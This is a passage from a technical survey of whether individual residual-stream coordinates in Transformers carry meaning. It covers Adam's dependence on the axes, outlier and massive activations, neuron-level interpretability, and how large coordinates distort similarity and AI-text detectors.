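The third experiment is the most informative. The code rotated the stream's vectors before each layer read them and undid the rotation when the layer wrote back, so the stream and the layers used different axes. The heavy tails appeared along the layers' axes. If rounding in the running sum had caused them, they should have appeared along the stream's axes, where the adding takes place.

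In the fourth experiment, each layer had its own axes, and the tails nearly vanished. One layer alone apparently produces only a small effect, which grows when many layers share the same axes. Performance didn't drop, so the axis preference looks like a side effect of training that the model doesn't need.

The axes that mattered were those along which the computer stored the weights, and the Adam optimizer is the strongest remaining candidate among the operations that depend on them. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed the effect to Adam but did not rule out that an unidentified mechanism also contributed.

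### How Adam depends on the axes

Training repeatedly computes the *gradient*, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves every weight against its gradient, in proportion to it. Adam instead keeps two running averages for each weight, $m_i$ of the gradient and $v_i$ of its square, and updates

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i} + \epsilon}.$$

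The step size $\eta$ is the same for all weights, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On the first step, after Adam's standard correction for the averages starting at zero, $m_i$ is the gradient $g_i$ and $v_i$ is $g_i^2$. The fraction is then $g_i/|g_i|$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, so every weight moves by the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient.

If two weights have gradient $(3, 1)$, SGD moves them by $-\eta(3, 1)$ and Adam moves them by $-\eta(1, 1)$. Along axes rotated by 45 degrees, using the earlier formula for the properties $a$ and $b$, the same gradient is $(\sqrt2, 2\sqrt2)$. Both entries are positive, so Adam again moves the weights by $-\eta(1, 1)$, but now along the rotated axes.

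| | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Step computed in the original axes | $-\eta(3, 1)$ | $-\eta(1, 1)$ |
| Step computed in the rotated axes | $-\eta(\sqrt2, 2\sqrt2)$ | $-\eta(1, 1)$ |
| The rotated step, converted back | $-\eta(3, 1)$ | $-\eta(\sqrt2, 0)$ |

SGD takes the same step with or without the rotation, but Adam's two steps are 45 degrees apart, even though the weights, data and loss are the same. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces the difference to Adam's squaring of individual gradient entries, which gives different results before and after a rotation. A variant that divides every weight's step by one shared number avoids this difference. In the example, that number would be the root of the mean squared gradient, which is $\sqrt{(9+1)/2} = \sqrt5$ before the rotation and $\sqrt{(2+8)/2} = \sqrt5$ after it. Adapting the step size therefore preserves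 the symmetry as long as all weights share the adaptation.

The same thing happens to the residual stream because row $i$ of a writing matrix determines what goes into coordinate $i$. Rotating the stream mixes the rows, and Adam treats the mixed entries differently from the originals. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) describes two networks that differ only by a rotation. If SGD trains both on the same data in the same order, their outputs stay identical after every step, but under Adam their outputs diverge. Singh observed this divergence inside attention heads, where the vectors that a head compares can also be rotated together without changing its output. Two Transformers that started as the same function differed from the first Adam step, by about 10,000 times as much as a pair that differed only by a tiny random disturbance. By the end of training, the matrices that determine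 which tokens attend to which differed by 56%.

Reordering the axes or flipping their signs makes no difference to Adam, because squaring the gradients removes their signs and the order of the entries doesn't matter. So although Adam can make some coordinates unusual, it doesn't inherently favor coordinate 5 over coordinate 300. Which coordinates stand out depends on the random starting weights and the data.

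An experiment that changes only the optimiser supports the diagnosis. A Transformer with 12 million parameters can learn to write simple children's stories with either Adam or SGD plus momentum. Momentum adds a running average of past gradients, and SGD with momentum respects rotations as plain SGD does. With Adam, the *excess kurtosis* of the residual stream (kurtosis minus 3) climbs above 100 during training. With SGD it stays near 0, even at the same loss, which SGD takes about 16 times as many steps to reach. This is one tiny model on one easy dataset, but the gap is large, and Elhage and colleagues had lacked this experiment.

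It remains unclear why the difference takes the form of a few huge coordinates. A simple attraction towards the axes can't explain it, because Adam's step in the example above pointed along a diagonal, as far from both axes as possible. Dependence on the axes means only that the native ones can end up different from others. We need experiments or a more detailed theory of training to learn how they differ.

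Adam does seem to benefit from its axes. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that it trains Transformers less well after a random rotation of the whole space of weights, while certain structured rotations do no harm or even help. The rotations that Elhage and colleagues inserted between layers were also structured, since each mixed only the entries within single rows or columns of a matrix, and they did no harm. Adam's benefit therefore apparently doesn't depend on the axes of the residual stream.

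### Normalisation and newer optimisers

Adam is only one cause of the outliers' size. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) measures kurtosis slightly differently. It computes the root-mean-square size of each coordinate over many inputs, then the kurtosis of those sizes about zero, which is 1 if all coordinates are equally large and $d$ if a single one dominates. The table gives its results for 125-million-parameter Transformers, with LayerNorm and with a redesigned block that has no standard normalisation layers.

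| Optimiser | With LayerNorm | Without |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, a common version of Adam | 61.4 | 12.0 |
| AdamW with $\epsilon$ raised from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 43.6 | 6.0 |
| SOAP | 5.1 | 1.2 |

Raising $\epsilon$ makes Adam's steps less adaptive for weights with small gradients. SOAP also runs AdamW, but along rotated axes that it computes from the gradients and updates during training. Its low scores are strong evidence that outliers follow whichever axes the optimizer rescales its updates along. Smaller learning rates also reduced the outliers.

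Removing normalisation helped just as consistently. At 7 billion parameters, the standard design reached an average kurtosis above 600, while the redesigned one peaked below 10, and both used AdamW. This is compatible with the earlier finding that LayerNorm isn't the cause, because Elhage and colleagues removed only the parts of LayerNorm that depend on the axes. Their variant still divided each vector by its size. That operation treats all directions alike, so it can't select an axis, but it can help an inequality grow once Adam has started it.

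An identity in the 2024 paper suggests how. Stack the vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of $n$ inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Then

$$n^2 d \cdot \mathrm{Kurt}(X) + \sum_{i \neq j} (X^{\top}X)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} (x_\alpha \cdot x_\beta)^2.$$

The right-hand side depends only on the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them, so rotation doesn't change it. The first term on the left is large when a few coordinates dominate, and the second is large when different coordinates rise and fall together. Rotation can only shift the total between these two terms.

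When a model represents many inputs by nearly parallel vectors, the total is large, which allows larger outliers. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the layer with the worst outliers (kurtosis above 1,000) also represented inputs the most similarly (average correlation above 0.8). He et al. acknowledge that this doesn't prove a causal link, because the second term could in principle account for the whole increase in the total.

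Muon, an optimiser that several laboratories have adopted since 2024, allows a test at a more realistic scale. It works on the gradient of a whole weight matrix, which can be written as $G = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ have perpendicular columns of length 1 and $\Sigma$ holds the strengths of the matching directions. Muon discards the strengths and steps along $UV^{\top}$. Rotating the stream by $Q$ turns $G$ into $QG$ and the step into $QUV^{\top}$, which is the old step rotated by the same $Q$. Muon therefore equalises the strengths of the gradient's own directions, whereas Adam equalises the sizes of individual entries.

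In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) combined Muon with a single-gain normalisation layer and an extra learned matrix that redistributes the large values from the token table. They trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Its excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with values as high as 1,818.56 in standard models. With its numbers compressed to 4 bits, it averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, against 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. They reported a training overhead of 2%. Because the experiment changed three things at once, it doesn't isolate Muon's contribution, but it shows that a Transformer of useful size can work well without oversized coordinates.

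Training with Muon doesn't by itself guarantee that a model's axes are arbitrary. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that developers usually still use Adam for embeddings and biases, and the embedding table writes directly into the residual stream. Changing the optimiser late also seems to have little effect. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), Muon gave lower activation kurtosis than Adam on four benchmarks, slightly higher kurtosis on two, and roughly the same on the other two. This is what we would expect if pretraining had already fixed the axes, because an optimiser that doesn't favour any set of axes has no tendency to undo an existing alignment.

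BERT and RoBERTa were trained with Adam, so their coordinates could have become unusual. A result about their native axes may not hold for a model such as Kimi K2, which was pretrained with a version of Muon.

### Can the axes be chosen freely?

If nothing in the task favours particular axes, a model should do equally well with others. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, tested this on language models of the GPT-2 small type, with 12 layers and 768 coordinates. "Off-axis" in the title means away from the directions that the unembedding uses to score the next token, not away from the coordinate axes. A feature could lie exactly on coordinate 300 and still be off-axis in Oskin's sense if the unembedding gave that coordinate no weight.

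Oskin found that attention blocks write at 75 to 96 degrees to the model's eventual prediction at every depth. The proposed reason is that attention averages vectors from many tokens, and averaging in the read-out directions would blur predictions together. Turning the averaged vectors 10 degrees towards the read-out did 64 times as much damage as turning them as far in a random direction. Without the averaging, the two turns did about equal damage.

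That leaves many directions in which a model could represent its intermediate concepts, and the directions differ between training runs. Oskin aligned two models that differed only in their random seed by their read-outs, which matched well. Their concepts were still 89.7 degrees apart on average, compared with 91.4 degrees for randomly oriented sets. Repeating the measurement within one model gave about 20 degrees, so noise doesn't explain the mismatch.

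These figures mean that a meaning found on coordinate 300 of one model should not be expected on coordinate 300 of another, even if both were trained the same way. They don't show whether either model keeps its concepts on individual coordinates, because both could keep one concept per coordinate in a different order and still look unrelated.

Next, Oskin chose the axes in advance. Before training, a program drew a random set of perpendicular directions $B$, and during training an additional penalty discouraged correlations between coordinates measured along $B$. If $M$ is the matrix of average products of those coordinates in one layer, the penalty is

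$$\sum_{i \neq j} \frac{M_{ij}^2}{M_{ii}M_{jj}}.$$

Dividing by the diagonal entries stops a model from lowering the penalty by making one coordinate much larger than the others. Seven of eight training runs succeeded, compared with five of nine without any intervention. In the layers concerned, squared correlations were 3 to 28 times smaller along the prescribed axes than along comparison axes. Scores on two language benchmarks stayed in the normal range, and *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose only from 19.1 to 19.5.

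So a Transformer can adopt a randomly chosen frame with almost no loss in performance. But uncorrelated coordinates aren't necessarily meaningful. Principal components are uncorrelated, and each can combine several properties. Oskin prescribed a statistical arrangement and didn't test whether any single direction in $B$ came to represent a concept.

In Oskin's ordinary models, the concepts also turned as a group by about 29 degrees from one layer to the next. A concept lying exactly on one axis would keep only $\cos^2 29° \approx 76\%$ of its squared length on that axis a layer later, so it is risky to assume that a coordinate keeps its role throughout the network.

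### Neurons have fixed axes

This freedom doesn't exist inside an MLP block, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, as the earlier example with $(1, -1)$ showed. Rotating the neurons therefore changes what the network computes. The architecture makes the neuron axes special, whichever optimiser trains the model, and the evidence that they carry meaning has grown quickly.

Arora and colleagues tested neurons on incomplete sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb should be singular. They ranked neurons by their estimated influence on the choice between two forms of a verb, kept the highest-ranked ones, and fixed the rest at their average values. They then measured *faithfulness*, the share of the model's original score gap between the correct and incorrect verbs that remains. If the gap is 4 points in the full model, 0 with every neuron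 fixed at its average, and 3.8 with only the highest-ranked neurons kept, faithfulness is 95%.

In Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons, roughly 100 were enough to control the choice. With a better method of estimating influence, about 200 neurons preserved the choice almost completely, and setting those 200 to their average activations while leaving the rest alone nearly abolished it. These neurons were therefore both sufficient and necessary for the model's behaviour on this task, though the task is simple and its sentences are built from templates.

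Cammarata makes a much broader claim, reporting that in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" had one main function, another 7% had two related ones, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has two. On this account, some neurons seem to respond to unrelated things because what they detect expanded gradually. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

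The percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on what qualifies as one job. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford University objects that the essay is little more than a hunch, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

Tigges and colleagues made firmer measurements in a companion study. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few specialised groups of neurons, the loss rose by only 2.9%. A judge model that had read a short description of a neuron could tell passages where it fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

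inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, then applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a greater number of them. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5% between the smallest and the largest model, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Each neuron may have a short description, but an explanation that needs 286,000 of them is hardly simple.

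Shone and Dunlap look at what a neuron adds to the stream rather than what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both in a context about a password cracker called John the Ripper and in one about who wrote the Gospel of John. It seems to have two unrelated jobs if judged by its inputs, but its output is the same. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers. This is in tension with the turning frame in Oskin's small models, but the methods and models differ too much to say which finding is more general. Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a fact usually takes many neurons, although those neurons tend to represent related concepts.

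### From clean neurons to coordinates

As noted earlier, the coordinates could be arbitrary even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, and the symmetry shows why. A rotated twin of BERT has the same neurons, firing for the same words with the same strength, but its coordinates are arbitrary mixtures of the original ones. (LayerNorm makes this only approximately true of BERT.)

The connection between neurons and coordinates is the matrix $W_{\text{out}}$. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe it, a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the stream. That vector is a column of $W_{\text{out}}$, with an entry for every residual coordinate. Let one neuron detect the past tense and write along $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$, and let another detect sport and write along $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$. With activations $h_1$ and $h_2$, the stream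 receives

$$\left(\frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt2},\ \frac{h_1 - h_2}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

Each of the two neurons represents a single property, but each coordinate mixes tense and sport equally. The coordinates would each represent a single property only if every column had one large entry and the rest were close to zero.

Most neurons are unlikely to write a property to a coordinate reserved for it, because neurons far outnumber coordinates. The base version of BERT has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in all, which write to 768 coordinates. Even if every neuron wrote to just one coordinate, each coordinate would collect the output of 48 neurons on average, plus whatever the attention blocks contribute. The coordinate could have a single meaning only if those 48 neurons all concerned the same property.

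The only direct comparison available supports this. Arora and colleagues found a hundredfold gap between neurons and the coordinates of the MLP output, so information about grammatical number that was concentrated in the neurons had evidently been spread over many coordinates by the time it entered the residual stream.

### Large coordinates and meaningful ones

Kurtosis depends only on how large the coordinates are relative to one another, so it can't show whether a large coordinate encodes a property. In the earlier vector of 1,280 entries, one entry of 20 raised the kurtosis to 74. The kurtosis would be the same whether that entry was 20 for every token of every text, or 20 in past-tense sentences and $-20$ in all others. In the first case the entry carries no information and deleting it removes no property, while in the second it identifies tense perfectly.

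Kurtosis can also miss meaningful axes. If each of an embedding's 768 coordinates recorded one yes/no property as $+1$ or $-1$, with both values equally likely, the embedding would fit the hypothesis perfectly, but its kurtosis would be about 1, lower than that of random axes. If each coordinate instead recorded a graded property with a normal distribution, the kurtosis would be 3, the same as for a random rotation.

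Rescaling also shows that kurtosis is independent of what a probe can predict. Multiplying one coordinate by 20 in every embedding sharply raises the kurtosis, but a probe can make the same predictions by dividing the matching weight by 20.

The hypothesis of Kuznetsov and colleagues lacked a reason why properties could settle on native coordinates despite the architecture's symmetry. Adam's dependence on the axes provides one, but it isn't evidence that properties do settle there. The kurtosis experiments didn't involve labelled properties such as tense or topic, and an optimiser that inflates a few coordinates might leave everything else about them arbitrary.

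## What do the coordinates with unusually large values encode?

The largest coordinates in a Transformer mostly track a token's position, how common it is and whether it is punctuation. Some of them are nearly constant and carry hardly any information. In 2024 Kuznetsov and colleagues cited four studies of these *outlier dimensions*, three of them as evidence that individual coordinates can have a meaning. The studies support that claim in a narrow sense, but they offer little evidence that syntax or topic is encoded in particular coordinates.

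Researchers define outliers differently, which makes the studies harder to compare. Some look for extreme weights in the normalisation layers, and others look for coordinates whose variance is at least five times the average.

### Disabling two coordinates out of 768

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) called a coordinate an outlier if its learned gain and learned constant were both at least three standard deviations from the mean in the final normalisation of at least half of the layers. BERT-base had two outliers, coordinates 308 and 381. Setting one coordinate's gain and constant to zero in all 12 layers holds it at zero after every layer, and changes only 24 of the model's 110 million parameters.

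The table shows the loss when the models predicted hidden words. For RoBERTa the threshold was two standard deviations.

| Model | Intact | Two random coordinates disabled | Two outliers disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

For BERT, the rise means the typical probability of the correct word fell about ninefold. Disabling the same pair in a BERT model already fine-tuned for a task lowered its score by 27.9 points on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and by 44.1 points on a test of sentence similarity. Disabling random pairs changed the scores by at most about a point.

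But when Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the two coordinates before fine-tuning, the losses shrank to 1.4 and 1.6 points, so the network could find or rebuild elsewhere whatever the coordinates had contributed. Disabling them only in the last layer did not harm word prediction, so the damage came mainly from what later layers did with the altered vectors. Kuznetsov and colleagues deleted coordinates only from the finished embedding and then retrained the classifier, so the large losses reported in 2021 have little bearing on their experiment.

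### Position and word frequency

In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) found that coordinate 588 of RoBERTa-base had the largest value in every token vector they examined, and coordinate 77 had the smallest in 88% of them. In BERT-base, the smallest value was usually on coordinate 557, not on 308 or 381. The two teams may have used different copies of the model, since Kovaleva and colleagues noticed that published copies of BERT-base have outliers on different coordinates.

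BERT and RoBERTa add a learned vector to each token to mark its position. In BERT, the vector for the first position already had an extreme value on coordinate 557. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 was the largest entry in 99.8% of the position vectors from the fourth onwards. Luo and colleagues then trained RoBERTa from scratch with and without position vectors, and only the model with them developed outliers. The model without them could not use word order and learned little about language, with a perplexity of 354 compared with 4.3 for the model with them, so the comparison doesn't isolate position as the cause.

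They also trained a linear probe to predict a token's position and found that the outliers contributed most to its scores. They measured a coordinate's contribution as $|w_i z_i|$, the magnitude of its weight times its value. The probe had no intercept, so a large, nearly constant coordinate could have acted as an intercept. It would then contribute heavily to every score without helping to distinguish positions.

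*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) linked the same coordinates to word frequency. The sizes of BERT's coordinates 308 and 381 correlated with how often a token appeared in the pretraining data, far more strongly than the sizes of random coordinates did. The correlation was strongest in the early layers for 308 and in the middle layers for 381. Disabling both coordinates also weakened a common attention pattern in which most tokens attend to punctuation and to the markers that BERT adds around each text.

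To test for a causal link, Puccetti and colleagues pretrained three smaller BERT models from the same starting weights. The table gives each model's MNLI accuracy before and after disabling the most damaging outlier.

| Training text | Intact | Outlier disabled |
|---|---|---|
| A separator token after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| About a tenth as many separators | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Separators after every sentence, half of frequent words replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

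Flattening the word frequencies nearly eliminated the effect, but it also corrupted the text and produced a worse model. The paper acknowledges that this could explain part of the change. The middle row also complicates the frequency explanation. If the outlier mattered because the separator is so frequent, using fewer separators should have reduced the damage, but the damage grew.

### How one coordinate can dominate similarity

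Large coordinates distort comparisons between embeddings even when they carry no information. Cosine similarity adds up one product per coordinate and divides by the lengths of the two vectors, so a coordinate that is large in both can account for nearly all of it. Take three texts with the embeddings

$$A = (20, 1, 1, 1, 1), \quad B = (20, 1, 1, 1, -1), \quad C = (20, 1, 1, -1, -1).$$

On the last four coordinates, $A$ and $B$ are fairly similar (cosine 0.5), while $A$ and $C$ are unrelated (cosine 0). With all five coordinates, the cosines are $402/404 = 0.995$ and $400/404 = 0.990$, so the vectors in each pair look almost identical.

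*Standardising* replaces each value $z_i$ with $(z_i - \mu_i)/\sigma_i$, where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are that coordinate's mean and standard deviation over many texts. If coordinate 1 has mean 20 and the others have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the first entry becomes 0 in all three vectors, and the similarities return to 0.5 and 0.

Subtracting the mean would have been enough here, but it isn't if the large coordinate also varies widely. Suppose its standard deviation is 10, and its value is 30 in $A$ and 10 in $B$. Subtracting the mean leaves 10 and $-10$, which gives a similarity of $-98/104 = -0.94$, as if the two texts were opposites. Also dividing by the standard deviation reduces these entries to 1 and $-1$ and gives a similarity of 0.2.

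Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found this problem in real models. Researchers already knew that Transformer embeddings are *anisotropic*, meaning they point in similar directions, so even randomly chosen tokens have a high average cosine similarity. The paper showed that much of this similarity comes from a handful of coordinates. One coordinate accounted for 88% of the average similarity in layer 11 of BERT, and one accounted for at least 99% in layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, another Transformer. When BERT's dominant coordinate was removed, the new similarities explained only about 5% of the variation in the old ones.

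The coordinates that dominated similarity mattered much less to the models' predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set these coordinates to zero in one layer at a time, and doing so in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the predicted words. The values of these coordinates depended strongly on whether a token was a full stop or the first in the text. Standardising the coordinates brought the models' similarity scores closer to human ratings of word similarity in almost every layer.

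Luo and colleagues had found a similar benefit from setting the outliers to zero. BERT's best correlation with human ratings on a sentence-similarity test rose from 0.586 to 0.631, and its accuracy at telling whether a word has the same sense in two sentences rose from 67.5% to 68.4%, so the outliers had been obscuring meaning. Zeroing them made almost no difference with a trained classifier, which can learn to ignore a coordinate. Accuracy on film-review sentiment went from 85.9% to 85.4% for BERT and from 88.4% to 88.7% for RoBERTa.

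### Massive activations

Some of the largest values appear on only a few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that the language model LLaMA2-7B produces them on coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The two largest averaged about 2,557 and $-1{,}507$, while a typical value was 0.2. Neither coordinate met the usual criteria for outliers that are large on many tokens.

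Setting four of these values to zero in one layer of LLaMA2-7B lowered its average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their averages instead left accuracy at 68.94%. The model depends on the values being large, but their small variations from text to text barely affect its accuracy. This is an extreme case of the problem described earlier, that zeroing a constant can do harm without removing any information.

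Normalisation probably explains much of the harm. Suppose a vector has those two large values and 4,094 others of size 0.2. Its root-mean-square size is about 46, so normalisation shrinks each ordinary value to about 0.004. Setting the two large values to zero reduces the root-mean-square size to 0.2, so each ordinary value becomes 1 after normalisation, over 200 times larger than the next block usually receives. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that this kind of rescaling is the outliers' main function, and that a model performs worse if it loses the outliers and has no substitute.

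Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how the values arise. In LLaMA2-7B, an MLP block near the start of the network adds approximately

$$\lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

to each affected coordinate $k$, where $h$ is the block's normalised input and $\lambda_k$ is a very large number. The direction $s$ is nearly the same for all the affected coordinates, so they rise together in fixed proportions. Between them they carry a single signal, which marks a few tokens as special. After normalisation these tokens have nearly constant vectors, which attention heads can use as a default place to attend. A block near the end of the network adds values of the opposite sign and cancels the spike.

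Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the trigger to one coordinate of the vector entering that early block, at a position fixed for each model. The massive values appear when this coordinate is large enough (or small enough, in some models). This is among the clearest examples of a native coordinate with a known causal role, but that role is to control the model's internal processing rather than to represent a property of the text.

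Mean pooling can turn a constant into information about the text. Suppose a coordinate is 2,600 at the first token and 0 everywhere else. After pooling over $T$ tokens it equals $2600/T$, which is 52 for a text of 50 tokens and 13 for one of 200, so it measures length exactly. Likewise, a coordinate that is large only at full stops becomes a measure of average sentence length. Both traits vary between websites and between text generators, so a detector could easily learn to use them and then fail on other texts. Outliers may harm detectors partly in this way, although for massive activations the effect would matter mostly in embeddings taken from middle layers, before the network cancels them.

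### Word prediction and fine-tuned tasks

The last layer has its own outliers. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied coordinates in that layer that are extreme for at least half of all inputs. Eight recent decoders each had 4 to 38 such coordinates, out of 3,584 to 5,120. Setting them to zero lowered next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12B and from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen-14B. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%.

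Without its outliers, Pythia predicted 11,116 different tokens instead of 7,504. With only its outliers, it predicted 195 different tokens and chose "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 texts. The 36 outliers added about as much to the scores of such frequently predicted words as the other 5,084 coordinates combined. Together, the outliers seem to encode a preference for common words, which the other coordinates can outweigh when a rarer word fits the context.

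This result, with random coordinates as a control, is good evidence that a small set of coordinates carries a function. The effect isn't universal, since removing the outliers hardly affected OPT-13B or Gemma-9B. In StableLM-12B, accuracy fell but the range of predicted words shrank instead of growing. BERT also behaved differently in the 2022 experiments, where disabling its outliers made it predict common words more often. Macocco and colleagues suggest that this difference may come from the type of model or from how each study chose its outliers.

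Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) make a more direct claim about meaning in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*. They fine-tuned eight models on five yes/no tasks, such as judging sentiment or detecting duplicate questions. They then classified texts by whether the highest-variance coordinate was above a threshold.

| Model | Full model, average accuracy | One coordinate |
|---|---|---|
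| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% |

GPT-2 lost little, but BERT and RoBERTa, the two encoders in the detection experiment, lost a lot. Other coordinates sometimes did better. On one task, BERT's fifth-largest outlier came within 0.6% of the full model's accuracy.

These results come from models already fine-tuned on the task being tested. Fine-tuning can make the label the main source of variation in the whole embedding, and many directions would then reveal it. Rudman and colleagues found that coordinates with higher variance predicted the label more accurately, which fits this explanation. Their experiment shows that fine-tuning can make an existing outlier coordinate encode the label, but it doesn't show that the coordinate encoded sentiment or any similar property after pretraining.

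### Can models work without outliers?

Several experiments suggest that preventing outliers doesn't make a model worse, provided the model has another way to do what the outliers do. If outliers held knowledge that the model needed, preventing them should make it worse. Sun, Chen and colleagues added learned constants to the attention blocks before training, and the models no longer developed massive activations. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) gave attention an explicit scaling factor that depends on the context, which eliminated the outliers and improved convergence in training. *A Unified View* reports that adding learned gates reduced outliers while maintaining or improving performance.

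Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed massive activations by changing the normalisation, without degrading language modelling. The models still directed much of their attention to a few default tokens. This pattern usually accompanies massive activations but evidently doesn't require them.

The choice of optimiser helps determine whether outliers line up with the axes, but it doesn't seem to be enough by itself to remove them. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that using the Muon optimiser alone left substantial outliers in 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. The full recipe described earlier removed them.

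The experiments suggest that a large value on a native coordinate is one of several ways a model can supply a constant or a scaling factor. Developers have practical reasons to avoid massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that those in Gemma 3 exceeded 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit number format, and caused numerical failures.

### Isotropy and the deleted coordinates

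In an appendix, Kuznetsov and colleagues measured how their deletions changed the shape of RoBERTa's embedding space, using average cosine similarity and *IsoScore*. IsoScore, introduced in 2022, roughly reflects the share of dimensions that a set of embeddings uses evenly, and a higher score means a more isotropic space. Its inventors estimated that BERT uses less than 20% of its dimensions evenly. Removing the harmful coordinates made the embeddings of both human and AI-written texts more isotropic, though by different amounts. Kuznetsov and colleagues conjectured that isotropy might be connected to how well a detector generalises, but left the question to later research.

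The measurement can't show which properties the deleted coordinates encoded. In the example with $A$ and $C$, deleting coordinate 1 lowers their similarity from 0.99 to 0, although that coordinate was the same in every text. Removing a few large coordinates will usually make a space more isotropic, whatever they encode. The link to generalisation is also uncertain. The appendix reports isotropy for RoBERTa, whose detectors gained little from the deletion, but not for BERT, whose detectors gained far more.

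Large coordinates could also hurt a detector in a simpler way. Logistic regression penalizes squared weights, regardless of how much each coordinate varies. If a one-standard-deviation change in a coordinate is to shift the score by 1, a coordinate with standard deviation 10 needs a weight of 0.1, for a penalty of 0.01, while one with standard deviation 1 needs a weight of 1, for a penalty of 1. Training therefore favors the high-variance coordinate even if both are equally informative. If that coordinate tracks punctuation or text length, the detector will rely on a trait that changes from one domain to the next.

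Standardising the embeddings before training would remove this preference without deleting any coordinates. If it improved transfer as much as the coordinate search did, the problem would have been the scale of the coordinates. If deletion still did better, the content of the deleted coordinates would matter. It would then make sense to probe them first for punctuation, length and word frequency, the traits researchers have found on BERT's and RoBERTa's largest coordinates.

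## Can a property be read or changed through a few coordinates?

A probe can often predict a grammatical property from a few dozen of a Transformer's coordinates, and overwriting a few hundred can switch the language a model writes in. These results are weaker evidence for axis-aligned features than they look, because the best few hundred axes capture a good part of almost any direction. Several of these experiments might therefore have worked about as well after a random rotation.

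### Small sets that predict grammar

Researchers began searching for informative units before Transformers dominated the field. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) studied LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time. They trained a logistic regression to predict a property, such as part of speech, from the network's hidden units, and ranked the units by the size of their weights. Then they kept only the top or bottom 10%. In one version they zeroed the other units and reused the trained classifier, and in the other they trained a new classifier on the kept units. The table gives the accuracy for English parts of speech.

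| Network | All units | Top 10%, same classifier | Bottom 10%, same classifier | Top 10%, retrained | Bottom 10%, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model | 93.5% | 69.8% | 15.8% | 89.1% | 80.6% |
| Language model | 92.9% | 54.2% | 18.4% | 85.8% | 62.4% |

After retraining, a classifier using only the lowest-ranked units in the translation model reaches 80.6% accuracy, so these units also carry the information, even though they look almost useless with the original classifier. Giving each word its most frequent tag scores 91.6%, so much of the probe's high accuracy may come from identifying the word.

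In the LSTM, names of months depended on a couple of units, while nouns depended on several dozen. But the architecture fixes the axes of an LSTM's units, because each unit passes through a nonlinear function, as MLP neurons do and residual coordinates do not.

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, studied this question in multilingual BERT. They use *intrinsic probing* to mean finding where in a vector a property is encoded, not just whether it is encoded. A greedy search was hard to use because it takes about 38,000 probes to choose 50 of 768 coordinates for a single property.

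Their solution was a probe that needs training only once. For each value $v$ of a property, such as past or present tense, it fits a normal distribution to the word vectors $h$:

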